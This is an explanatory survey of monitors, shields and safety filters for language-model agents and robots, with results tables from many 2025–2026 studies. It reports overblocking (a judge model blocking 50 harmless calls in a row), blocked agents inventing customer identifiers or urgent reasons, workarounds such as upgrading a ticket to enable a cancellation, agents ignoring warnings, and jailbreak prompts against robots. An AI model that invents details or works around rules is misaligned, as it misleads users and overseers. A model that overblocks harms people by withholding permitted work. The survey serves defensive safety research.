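A monitor that intervenes only at the last action before a violation can be too late to prevent it. A household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on hasn't yet broken a rule against leaving the stove unattended for ten minutes, but it may soon be unable to get back in time. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a future violation and intervenes early.

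A developer first picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard then watches recorded episodes and counts how often each state follows another. If it has seen state $s$ a total of $n_s$ times, followed by $s'$ on $n_{ss'}$ of those occasions, and $k_s$ next states are possible, it estimates

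$$P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n_{ss'}+1}{n_s+k_s}$$

The added 1 keeps a possible transition from getting a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet. If a transition never occurred in 30 visits to a state and three next states are possible, its estimated probability is 1/33, or about 3%.

The probability of staying safe from a state is the average over its possible next states:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, P_{\text{safe}}(s')$$

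The probability is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 once the task has ended safely. The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, so a higher threshold makes the monitor more cautious.

This method gives only probabilistic assurance, and the tested models used too few recorded episodes to provide even that. ProbGuard calculates that 95% confidence that an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth would require 530 to 100,000 episodes for the household models and 185 to 1,016 for the driving models, but they used 30. Even with enough episodes, an error of 10 percentage points would be far too large for a hard constraint with a target of one violation in 100,000. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state, so it can be wrong if the facts chosen to describe that state leave out something important.

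The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that isn't based on a language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in separate safe runs, but its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest would be useless. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe runs, and at 0.7, in all of them.

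In the household tests, with gpt-4o-mini controlling a simulated robot, the researchers compared two interventions. One halted the robot, and the other added a warning to the model's prompt:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
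| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Some episodes were unsafe even at the strictest setting. The robot completed far more tasks with the warning than with halting at the same threshold, but the model could ignore the warning, and more than five times as many episodes were unsafe.

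## What happens after an action is blocked

When an action is blocked, the task is still unfinished. The agent may repeat the same call, invent the missing information, look for a way around the rule, or give up. Sometimes it has already taken a step that leaves no permitted way to finish.

### A permitted step into a dead end

Suppose a shop lets an agent modify each order only once, and a customer wants to swap both the lamp and the shirt in one order:

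| Proposed call | Decision | Ways left to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the lamp | Allow (first modification) | None |
| Swap the shirt | Block (second modification) | None |

The agent has broken no rule, and the monitor has worked correctly. A single call to swap both items would have worked, but the first swap made that impossible. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) enforces a rule of this kind, called modify_once, in the simulated shop of τ²-bench.

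A monitor that checks whether the agent can still comply with the rules would also allow the first swap, because the agent could stop there without breaking any. To prevent the dead end, the monitor must also treat the customer's request as a rule that requires the agent to have swapped both items by the end of the episode. Swapping only the lamp makes that impossible, so the monitor can block it while the combined call is still available.

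*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that treats an episode as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. The monitor blocks any call that would break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable.

### How agents respond to a block

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. When blocked agents learned only that a call had not run, they often repeated it, making 983 blocked calls in attempts at 620 different actions. When they also learned which rule they had broken and received a hint, blocked calls fell to 719. The share of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Even a perfect agent would score well below 100% on this measure, because the policy forbids some of the actions outright.

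Explaining a refusal can also show the agent what to invent. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight, which the rules allow only for an urgent reason. When the booking tool refused and mentioned that the reason was missing, agents often made one up. MENTOR instead suggests the same booking in economy class. In one run the agent invented a reason anyway, and MENTOR blocked the call because the user's request had not included one.

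Agents that got no such suggestion sometimes stalled. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without offering an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. In another task, a judge model wrongly required the user's confirmation before every step and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

Other agents look for another way to finish the task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent might use another scanner or upload the file unscanned. A rule against uploading any file that hasn't been scanned prevents the second, but a rule about how to use the scanner does not. In a test by He and colleagues, an agent without guardrails upgraded a ticket to business class so that the booking would qualify for cancellation. They call this an unintended workaround,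 but none of their 24 formal airline rules appears to forbid it.

A program can sometimes find a permitted version of a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that had failed because of an argument value, and their program found a provably permitted change for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown.

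Developers also have to decide when to stop retrying. The system in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows a set number of attempts, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

### The Verifier Tax study

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the original τ-bench tasks. In the supervised setups, one model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked the proposal before it ran. After a rejection, it received a critique and could try again, up to three attempts per turn. A separate program later searched the records for violations. The table compares agents that had no checker with agents whose checker had the policy rules:

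| Model and domain | Success, no checker | Success without a violation, no checker | Success, checker | Success without a violation, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet most successful episodes still contained a violation. The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one shop episode without a checker, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the invented details, and the episode counted as a success.

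The checker often missed invented identifiers, because a model reading text has trouble identifying where an identifier came from. The 94% figure for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found invented identifiers in 93.7% of that model's shop episodes. Either the 94% figure covers only violations that the checker could detect, or the audit also counted attempts that the checker had blocked.

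Some violations got through because the system was designed to run the agent's last proposal anyway after three rejections in one turn. This happened in 28 of the 1,980 supervised episodes, and only one of those ended in success, so it explains few of the unsafe successes. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the episode.

Reported recovery rates, meaning the share of episodes with at least one block that still ended in success, range from 21% down to nearly zero. The lowest rate, for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, is based on only three safety rejections. The low rates mostly reflect weak agents, since even episodes with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for episodes with a rejection but no tool error. However, success fell to 7.7% when an episode had both.

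Dantas and colleagues interpret the study as showing that agents invent identifiers to get around blocked routes. But GPT-OSS-20B had no violation-free successes even without a checker, so blocking can't be the main cause. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because nobody has replicated the study. The study does clearly show that checking increases token use, with supervised agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

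### Proving a plan before any tool runs

He and colleagues' system, Soteria, checks the whole route before the agent sets out. It works in five steps:

1. A language model drafts the rules as formulas, and people correct them. It also drafts a contract for each tool, stating what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards.
2. For each task, the model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a flowchart whose boxes are stages and whose arrows are tool calls or decisions. A guard is a condition that must hold before the agent can follow an arrow.
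3. Dafny tries to prove that the plan follows the rules. If the proof fails, the model learns which rule caused the problem and rewrites the plan, up to eight times.
4. While the agent works, a monitor checks every call against the same rules.
5. After a block, the agent sees the reason and the remaining part of the plan.

The faulty cancellation plan from the airline example splits once the agent knows the hours $h$ since purchase. One arrow, with the guard $h \le 24$, leads to the cancellation, and the other, with the guard $h > 24$, leads to a refusal. Dafny first checks that every call satisfies its tool's contract. It then checks that the plan can't get stuck. If $K$ is everything known at a stage and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the guards on its outgoing arrows, then

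$$K \Rightarrow g_1 \vee g_2 \vee \dots \vee g_n$$

must always hold. It does here, but with the guards $h < 24$ and $h > 24$, the agent would have nowhere to go with a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

Finally, Dafny follows every path, logging its calls, and checks the rules at the end of each one. The path that cancels never checks flown status, so the proof fails and the model has to add the check. In the shop example, a plan with two separate swaps would also fail, before the agent had modified anything. The proof does not guarantee that the customer will get what they want, because a plan that ends in a refusal can pass.

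The model can also reuse sub-plans that Dafny has already proved, such as one for refunds. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly proved one. The agent may also depart from a proved plan. In both cases, the monitor still blocks any call that would break a rule. The plan shrinks as results arrive, so if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, only the refusal remains. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan, which would stop the agent from looking up a second booking that the customer mentions.

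### Soteria's results and costs

He and colleagues compared Soteria with three other safeguards. NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA, has a language model judge each call. AgentSpec used He and colleagues' own rules, translated into its language. Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions before each call and others that must always hold. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 50 airline tasks:

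| Safeguard | Completed | Completed without a violation | Rules kept | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 52% | 82% | $0.32 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 70% | 54% | 82% | $0.33 |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 56% | 86% | $0.34 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 56% | 50% | 84% | $0.33 |
| Soteria | 88% | 88% | 100% | $0.80 |

Soteria had no violations with any of four models on 207 tasks across three benchmarks. In the shop, Opus completed 90.4% of tasks without a violation when it used Soteria, compared with 46.5% when it had no guardrails. Much of that gain had little to do with recovery from blocks, because the plan specified which change to make and when. Without guardrails, Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one and handed the customer over to a human in 23 tasks.

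To see what each part contributed, the team added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Success here means completing a task without a violation:

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With proof | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With proof and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
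| With proof, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Planning alone left many violations. Adding the monitor removed them and produced the largest rise in success. The team didn't test the monitor without a plan, so the table can't show how much of that rise depended on the plan.

A smaller comparison suggests that the plan's benefit may be modest for some models. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Compliance differed more clearly, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

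Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan at every turn. On the airline tasks, it raised the cost 2.5-fold for Opus and almost sevenfold for Gemini 3 Flash. Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files, documents and terminal commands, needs only one plan per task. There, Soteria cut the cost of running Opus by more than half.

However, success rates on Toolathlon were low. Without guardrails, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%), but only 5 (11.6%) without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 8 (18.6%), all without a violation. Soteria therefore increased the number of tasks completed without a violation by three, but reduced the total number completed by five.

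### Enforcing obligations

Toolathlon's read-back rule is a liveness obligation: the agent must read a file after writing it. NeMo Guardrails could block a write if no read came before it, but it couldn't make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria's planner can add the read-back to the plan, and Dafny can prove that every path from a write to the end includes it. The agent may still skip the step, so the monitor checks for unmet obligations when the agent finishes.

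An agent can also meet this obligation by writing files less often. Gemini 3 Flash wrote files 281 times without guardrails and 62 times with Soteria, but it completed one more task with Soteria.

MENTOR keeps a list of open duties, such as a trip the agent still has to book. After each permitted call, it reminds the agent of these duties and suggests a call that would help. It also blocks the agent from finishing while a duty is open. In the main tests, it lifted this block after 25 calls, so an agent that ignored every reminder could still leave a duty undone. On airline tasks without a live customer, the chance of five successful runs in a row rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

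A program can also compute which actions the agent must still take. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, do this for a voice assistant in a car. One rule requires the assistant to close every window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The program predicts the state of the car after the proposed action. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, it returns two ready-made calls that close the first two.

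In a test on 30 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the system did slightly better than the organisers' baseline, solving 53.3% of tasks in all three attempts compared with 50.0%, but it used more than four times as many tokens. It doesn't guarantee compliance, because after a limited number of revisions the assistant's draft goes ahead even if problems remain.

### Does enforcement lower task success?

Published results differ on whether blocking actions raises or lowers task success. Simple gates raised success for gpt-4o-mini, while a judge that blocked most calls lowered it for a small open model. In Sankar and colleagues' test, success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when agents received only a refusal. When they also received the rule and a hint, it was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without a monitor. According to Dantas and colleagues, Agent-C raised GPT-5's task success because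 it generates a permitted call instead of only blocking the forbidden one. Soteria produced a larger rise for Opus, according to He and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Sankar and colleagues count every completed task, while the results for Agent-C and Soteria count only tasks completed without a violation. Opus without guardrails completed 52% of the airline tasks within the rules and another 12% with a violation. Suppose a perfect monitor affected only that 12%:

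| | All completed tasks | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64% | 52% |
| Monitor, agent never recovers | 52% | 52% |
| Monitor, agent recovers half the time | 58% | 58% |
| Monitor, agent always recovers | 64% | 64% |

With a recovery rate of one half, the same monitor lowers one success score by six points and raises the other by six. Soteria's 88% is well above the last row, so at least 24 points of its 36-point gain must come from tasks that the agent had not completed at all without guardrails.

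The effect of blocking an action on task success also depends on the benchmark's tools and grading. If a forbidden cancellation would leave the final database wrong, the task would fail anyway, so blocking the cancellation can only help. This probably explains much of the gain from simple gates. But when an agent skips a required check and the database still ends up correct, blocking its action may cause a task to fail that would otherwise have passed.

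Enforcement also helps more when the agent can find another way to complete the task within the rules. The models in the Verifier Tax study seldom did so under any setup, whereas Opus could follow a detailed plan. The type of feedback probably matters too, but the evidence is weak. When Sankar and colleagues varied only the feedback, a hint did two points better than a bare refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these studies compared a bare refusal, a hint, a suggested call and a full plan on the same agents, so the contribution of each is still unknown.

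## Shields and safety filters for robots

A monitor that blocks only the last action before a violation often acts too late, because the robot may already be moving too fast to stop. A shield therefore allows an action only if the robot could still avoid every violation afterward.

### States from which the robot can stay safe

To build a shield, a developer first writes a model of the environment that gives the next state for every state and action. A program then uses the model to find the safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can avoid a violation forever. While the robot works, the shield allows only actions that lead to a state in the safe set.

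The program finds the safe set by elimination. It first removes the states that already break the rule. It then removes every state from which all available actions lead to a removed state, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. If the environment can respond to an action in several ways, the program rules the action out when any of those responses leads to a removed state. Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, so the shield never blocks all of the robot's actions, provided the model is right.

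Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the same idea as a formula from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Let $h(s)$ be negative in states that break the rule, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. Then

$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

is the lowest value that $h$ will reach if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. If $V(s)$ is negative, a violation is unavoidable.

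Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and $h$ is its distance from the wall. It can brake at $a$ = 2 m/s², so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. The safe set contains every state in which the distance $d$ is at least that large. The robot is 0.40 m from the wall, moves at 1.0 m/s and makes a decision every 0.1 s:

| Command for the next 0.1 s | Distance left afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
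|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 1.2 m/s | 0.29 m | 0.36 m | Refuse |
| Hold 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | Allow |
| Brake to 0.8 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.16 m | Allow |

If the robot holds its speed, the shield will block it from doing so again, because that would leave only 0.20 m, too little to stop in. But the shield will allow the robot to slow gently to 0.9 m/s, which leaves 0.205 m, slightly more than the 0.2025 m it needs to stop from that speed. A check only for contact within the next 0.1 s would let the robot hold its speed until it was about 0.10 m from the wall, far too late to stop.

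Suppose the sensor reads 0.40 m when the wall is really 0.34 m away. The shield still lets the robot hold its speed, which leaves it 0.24 m from the wall instead of 0.30 m. Even with full braking from then on, the robot hits the wall at 0.2 m/s. A developer can prevent this by subtracting the largest possible sensing error from every reading. With 6 cm subtracted, the shield no longer lets the robot hold its speed, and the robot brakes in time. However, the robot then always keeps farther from objects than it needs to.

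Elimination is practical only for small models. If each variable can take 100 values, a model of distance and speed has 10,000 states, but a model of the positions and speeds of an arm's seven joints has 10<sup>28</sup>. For arms, developers usually replace the list of safe states with a formula.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula $h(x)$ that is at least zero in every state of the safe set and negative outside it. The developer has to show that from every safe state the robot has some command that satisfies

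$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ can fall quickly, but it cannot fall at the boundary itself, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

A safety filter uses this condition to make the smallest correction to a proposed command:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

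If the proposed command satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it. Suppose an arm can change its velocity instantly, $h$ is its distance from a flat wall, and $\alpha(h) = 10h$, with $h$ in metres and speeds in metres per second. At 5 cm from the wall, the arm may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the controller proposes 0.8 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and keeps the sideways speed.

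Real robots can't change speed instantly, so $h$ has to allow for braking. One choice is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. At the boundary of that safe set, the barrier condition permits only full braking, as the shield does. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the same braking distance to the clearance that each robot in a group must keep from its neighbours.

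### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a barrier filter called AEGIS for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. A separate vision-language model identifies the one object in the scene most likely to get in the way. An object detector locates it in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and a program fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the end-effector, the gripper assembly at the end of the arm. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Correcting a command takes about a third of a millisecond, which fits easily into a loop that runs 20 times a second.

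To test the filter, Hu and colleagues created a simulated benchmark called SafeLIBERO. It takes 16 tabletop tasks from an earlier benchmark, LIBERO, and adds an obstacle either close to the target object or on the path to it. Each of the resulting 32 scenarios ran 50 times. The robot model was π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model:

| Movements allowed | Filter | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
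|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| All | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| No rotation of the gripper | None | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| No rotation of the gripper | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |

The filter raised task completion because collisions often spoil the task, for example when a fallen obstacle hides the target. On the longest tasks, however, completion with all movements allowed fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the model may then fail to return the arm to more familiar positions.

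### Why filters with a proof still allow collisions

Hu and colleagues prove that the end-effector will never touch the obstacle if AEGIS identifies the obstacle correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. With all movements allowed, 31.1% of episodes still had a collision. Hu and colleagues blame most of these collisions on perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or made its ellipsoid too small. AEGIS makes the last error more likely by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements. On a wine bottle, these points could include the neck.

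The proof also covers only the end-effector, so the forearm can still hit something. The ellipsoid around the end-effector has a fixed size, so a long object in the gripper may stick out of it.

Discrete time steps can also cause errors, because the barrier condition applies at every instant but a computer holds each command until its next decision. With $\alpha(h)=10h$ and 20 decisions a second, the arm in the earlier example covers at most half of the remaining distance per step and never reaches the wall. With $\alpha(h)=30h$, the filter would let the arm approach at 1.5 m/s from 5 cm away, and the arm would hit the wall because it would travel 7.5 cm before the next decision. Guo and colleagues, whose controller also has a continuous-time proof, still saw violations in under 2% of cases. They attribute these to discrete time steps, each robot's partial view of its surroundings, and a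 limit on how many neighbours the controller considers.

Safety filters also have trouble with contact, because a robot has to touch the object it picks up and the filter can't keep it away from everything. If an obstacle is right beside the target, the gripper has to open, descend and close in a narrow space. A margin around the obstacle wide enough to allow for sensing errors may then cover the target too, so the developer must either shrink the margin or have the robot leave the object where it is.

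Sometimes no available command satisfies the barrier condition. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s only 0.20 m from a wall would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², but the robot in the example can brake at only 2 m/s². A shield would not have let it get into that state, but a person who steps into its path can put it there without warning. Two obstacles approaching from opposite sides can also require corrections in opposite directions. The filter can then only brake as hard as possible, and the proof no longer applies.

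### Coding agents that restate the rule and hit the obstacle

AEGIS edits one movement at a time, so it can stop the arm from hitting a bottle but can't plan a way around it, which a language model might be able to do. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, in which a language model writes the robot's control program. It ran each of the 32 SafeLIBERO scenarios ten times. The prompt told the agent not to touch the obstacle, and an episode counted as a collision if the obstacle moved by more than 1 mm.

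The agents recognised the obstacle and mentioned the rule in their reasoning, but often hit the obstacle anyway. In one episode, the robot had to put orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. The agent acknowledged the bottle, then moved the gripper at grasping height along the shortest line, which passed through the bottle. Models made a similar mistake in atomic chess, where they worked out that a move was bad and then played it.

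Xu and colleagues compared three setups. In the first, the language model controlled the robot alone. In the second, it also had skills, meaning stored routines that had worked on earlier tasks and a trained grasping policy. The third added SafeHarness, which checks planned movements from outside the model.

| Language model | Setup | Tasks completed | Collisions avoided | Completed without a collision |
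|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Model alone | 31.3% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | With skills | 56.2% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | With skills and SafeHarness | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | With skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | With skills and SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

Skills made GPT-6-Astra better at finishing tasks but worse at avoiding the obstacle. The drop in collision avoidance from 62.5% to 34.4% exaggerates the harm, because without skills the agent often failed before it got near the obstacle. But the rate in the last column, which counts only completed tasks, also fell, from 30.9% to 18.8%. With GPT-5.5, the share of tasks completed without a collision rose overall but fell from 25.6% to 13.1% where the obstacle stood beside the target. Xu and colleagues explain that the agents replayed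 routines learned in scenes without obstacles instead of adapting them to the rule.

SafeHarness makes the agent plan a route before the arm moves. A vision model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a series of points for the gripper to pass through. An ordinary program rejects the route if the gripper, or anything it is holding, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent must then propose another. If the arm gets stuck, the agent plans again from where the arm stopped. The program also stores the obstacle's position outside the model's context.

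A second check covers the moment of contact. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle when it reaches the target, SafeHarness has it approach from the side farthest from the obstacle or turns it to give it room to open. The two checks together raised collision avoidance with GPT-6-Astra by 57.5 percentage points. The route check alone raised it to 80.0%, and the contact check alone raised it to 49.4%. The language model, skills and scenes were the same in each case, so the checks caused the gain.

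On a real robot arm with two obstacles in each scene, SafeHarness with GPT-5.5 avoided collisions in 82.5% of 40 trials, while the agent without SafeHarness's checks avoided them in 45%.

SafeHarness did better than AEGIS on the same benchmark, but the two results are hard to compare. AEGIS filtered the movements of π0.5, which avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without a filter. The GPT-6-Astra agent with skills avoided them in 34.4% without SafeHarness. AEGIS improved on its lower starting rate by 51.8 points, almost as much as SafeHarness did. Episodes with SafeHarness could also last up to 900 steps, compared with 300 or 550 for AEGIS, and more steps make it easier to finish a task. SafeHarness comes with no proof, and its best setup still hit the obstacle in 26 of 320 episodes.

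### Keeping learned movements within limits

A robot model trained only on demonstrations that keep the rules can still break them. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, tested this with four simulated two-armed tasks. They based each joint's position limits on the lowest and highest positions in the training demonstrations, so the demonstrations complied by design. They then trained two models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on those demonstrations and tested them in the same kinds of scene. π0.5 stayed within the position limits in only 51.4% of steps, and Fast-WAM in 23.0%. With a speed limit added, the figures fell to 48.1% and 20.0%.

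These limits are very tight, which probably explains part of the result. Many of the lower limits are exactly zero, so a tiny overshoot by a joint resting at zero counts as a violation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to imitate compliant behaviour without learning where the limits are, but it doesn't show that half of π0.5's movements were dangerous.

Ma and colleagues' remedy works inside the model. Both models start from random numbers and turn them into a sequence of joint positions through a series of small updates. ActSafeGuard shortens any update that would cross a limit so that it ends exactly at the limit. If $x$ is the current point, $d$ the proposed update and each limit has the form $a_i^\top x \le b_i$, the model takes the fraction

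$$s = \min\left(1,\ \min_{i:\,a_i^\top d>0} \frac{b_i - a_i^\top x}{a_i^\top d}\right)$$

of the update. Suppose a joint is at 0.9 with a limit of 1.0, and the model proposes to move it by 0.2 and a second joint by 0.1. Then $s$ is one half, and the joints move by 0.1 and 0.05. The more common method, projection, goes to the nearest permitted point instead, so the joints would move by 0.1 and 0.1. Both methods keep every step within the limits.

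ActSafeGuard differs in that it is also active during training, so the model learns to steer along a limit instead of pushing against it. The table gives task success with both position and speed limits in force. Truncation generates the whole sequence and then clips it.

| Method | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| No limits enforced | 75.25% | 83.25% |
| Projection | 76.25% | 75.50% |
| Truncation | 76.75% | 81.75% |
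| ActSafeGuard | 81.50% | 83.00% |

When Ma and colleagues prevented the model from learning through the shortened updates, it still stayed within every limit, but its success rate at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%. In another task, success fell only from 97% to 95%, so the benefit of this learning varies a lot between tasks.

ActSafeGuard kept 100% of steps within the limits because they apply to the joint positions that the model commands, which the program knows exactly. An arm that obeys every joint limit can still hit an obstacle. The same method would work for obstacles only if the developer could write their positions as limits, and those positions would be estimates.

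### Monitors for task plans

Some robot rules concern the order of whole actions, such as "don't pick up the pie before putting the salmon in the freezer". A monitor can check them in much the same way as it checks tool calls. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had GPT-4 translate such rules into linear temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events. The pie rule becomes

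$$\neg\,\text{grabbed(pie)}\ \ U\ \ \text{in(salmon, freezer)}$$

where $U$ means "until". Experts check each formula, and a program converts them all into an automaton that follows the robot's actions. If the next action would break a rule, or leave no way to satisfy all the rules later, the Safety Chip blocks it and tells the model why.

In simulated household tasks with up to five rules, agents that had the rules in their prompt followed them in 56% of episodes. With the Safety Chip and formulas that experts had checked, agents followed the rules in 100% of episodes and completed 98% of tasks. Without the experts' check, compliance was 84% in one set of tasks and 94% in the other, because some rules were translated into formulas incorrectly. On a real robot with more than five rules, the agent with the rules in its prompt broke at least one in every run, while the Safety Chip prevented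 all violations. These experiments used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and current models would probably do better from the prompt alone.

With the Safety Chip, someone must write each rule for each place. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) automates this step with a system called RoboGuard. The developer gives it general rules, such as "do not harm humans". A language model that never sees the user's messages uses these rules and the robot's current map to write specific formulas, for example that the robot must not drive to a spot where a person is standing. A program then tests the planned actions against the formulas and replaces the plan if it violates them.

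Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with prompts designed to trick a robot into harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit. RoboGuard cut the success rate of the strongest attack prepared in advance from 92.3% to 2.3%. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. All ten harmless tasks still worked.

A theorem guarantees that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. When the model wrote the formulas without reasoning first, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one real-world run, it allowed the robot to explore because the map contained no people, and it wrote a rule against hitting a person only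 after the robot found one.

### Filters that take a rule in plain language

A barrier function for "stay away from the milk box" doesn't help with "stay away from the wine bottle". Tabbara and colleagues trained one filter to handle many such rules. A neural network takes the rule as input, along with either camera images or exact object positions, and estimates the value $V$ for each action the robot might take. If the estimate for the proposed action is too low, the filter checks a set of alternatives and, from those it rates as safe, chooses the one closest to the original. They ran each setup in 50 scenes per task. In the wiping task, success means the average share of dirt removed.

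| Filter | Grabbing: collisions | Grabbing: success | Wiping: collisions | Wiping: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Camera images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |

The filter responds to the rule. In scenes with two objects, the robot touched the object the rule named in 26% of grabbing runs and the other object in 74%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, collisions with the named object rose to 52%.

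Exact positions didn't reduce collisions any further in the grabbing task, so poor vision can't be the main problem. The network's estimates of $V$ must often be wrong, and a wrong estimate removes the guarantee that a computed $V$ would give. Training such a filter also requires labelled violations, and vision-language models aren't yet reliable enough to label them. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 of these models, and the most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of violations in images.

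### Letting the language model set only the goals

If a language model can't reliably move an arm past a mug, a developer can have the model choose where the cup should go and leave the movement to a certified controller, which engineers have already proved safe. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems. The language model sets a goal or a parameter every few seconds or minutes, while the controller adjusts the motors every few milliseconds. Du and Chan conclude that the available guarantees weaken as the model acts more directly on the fast motor-control loop.

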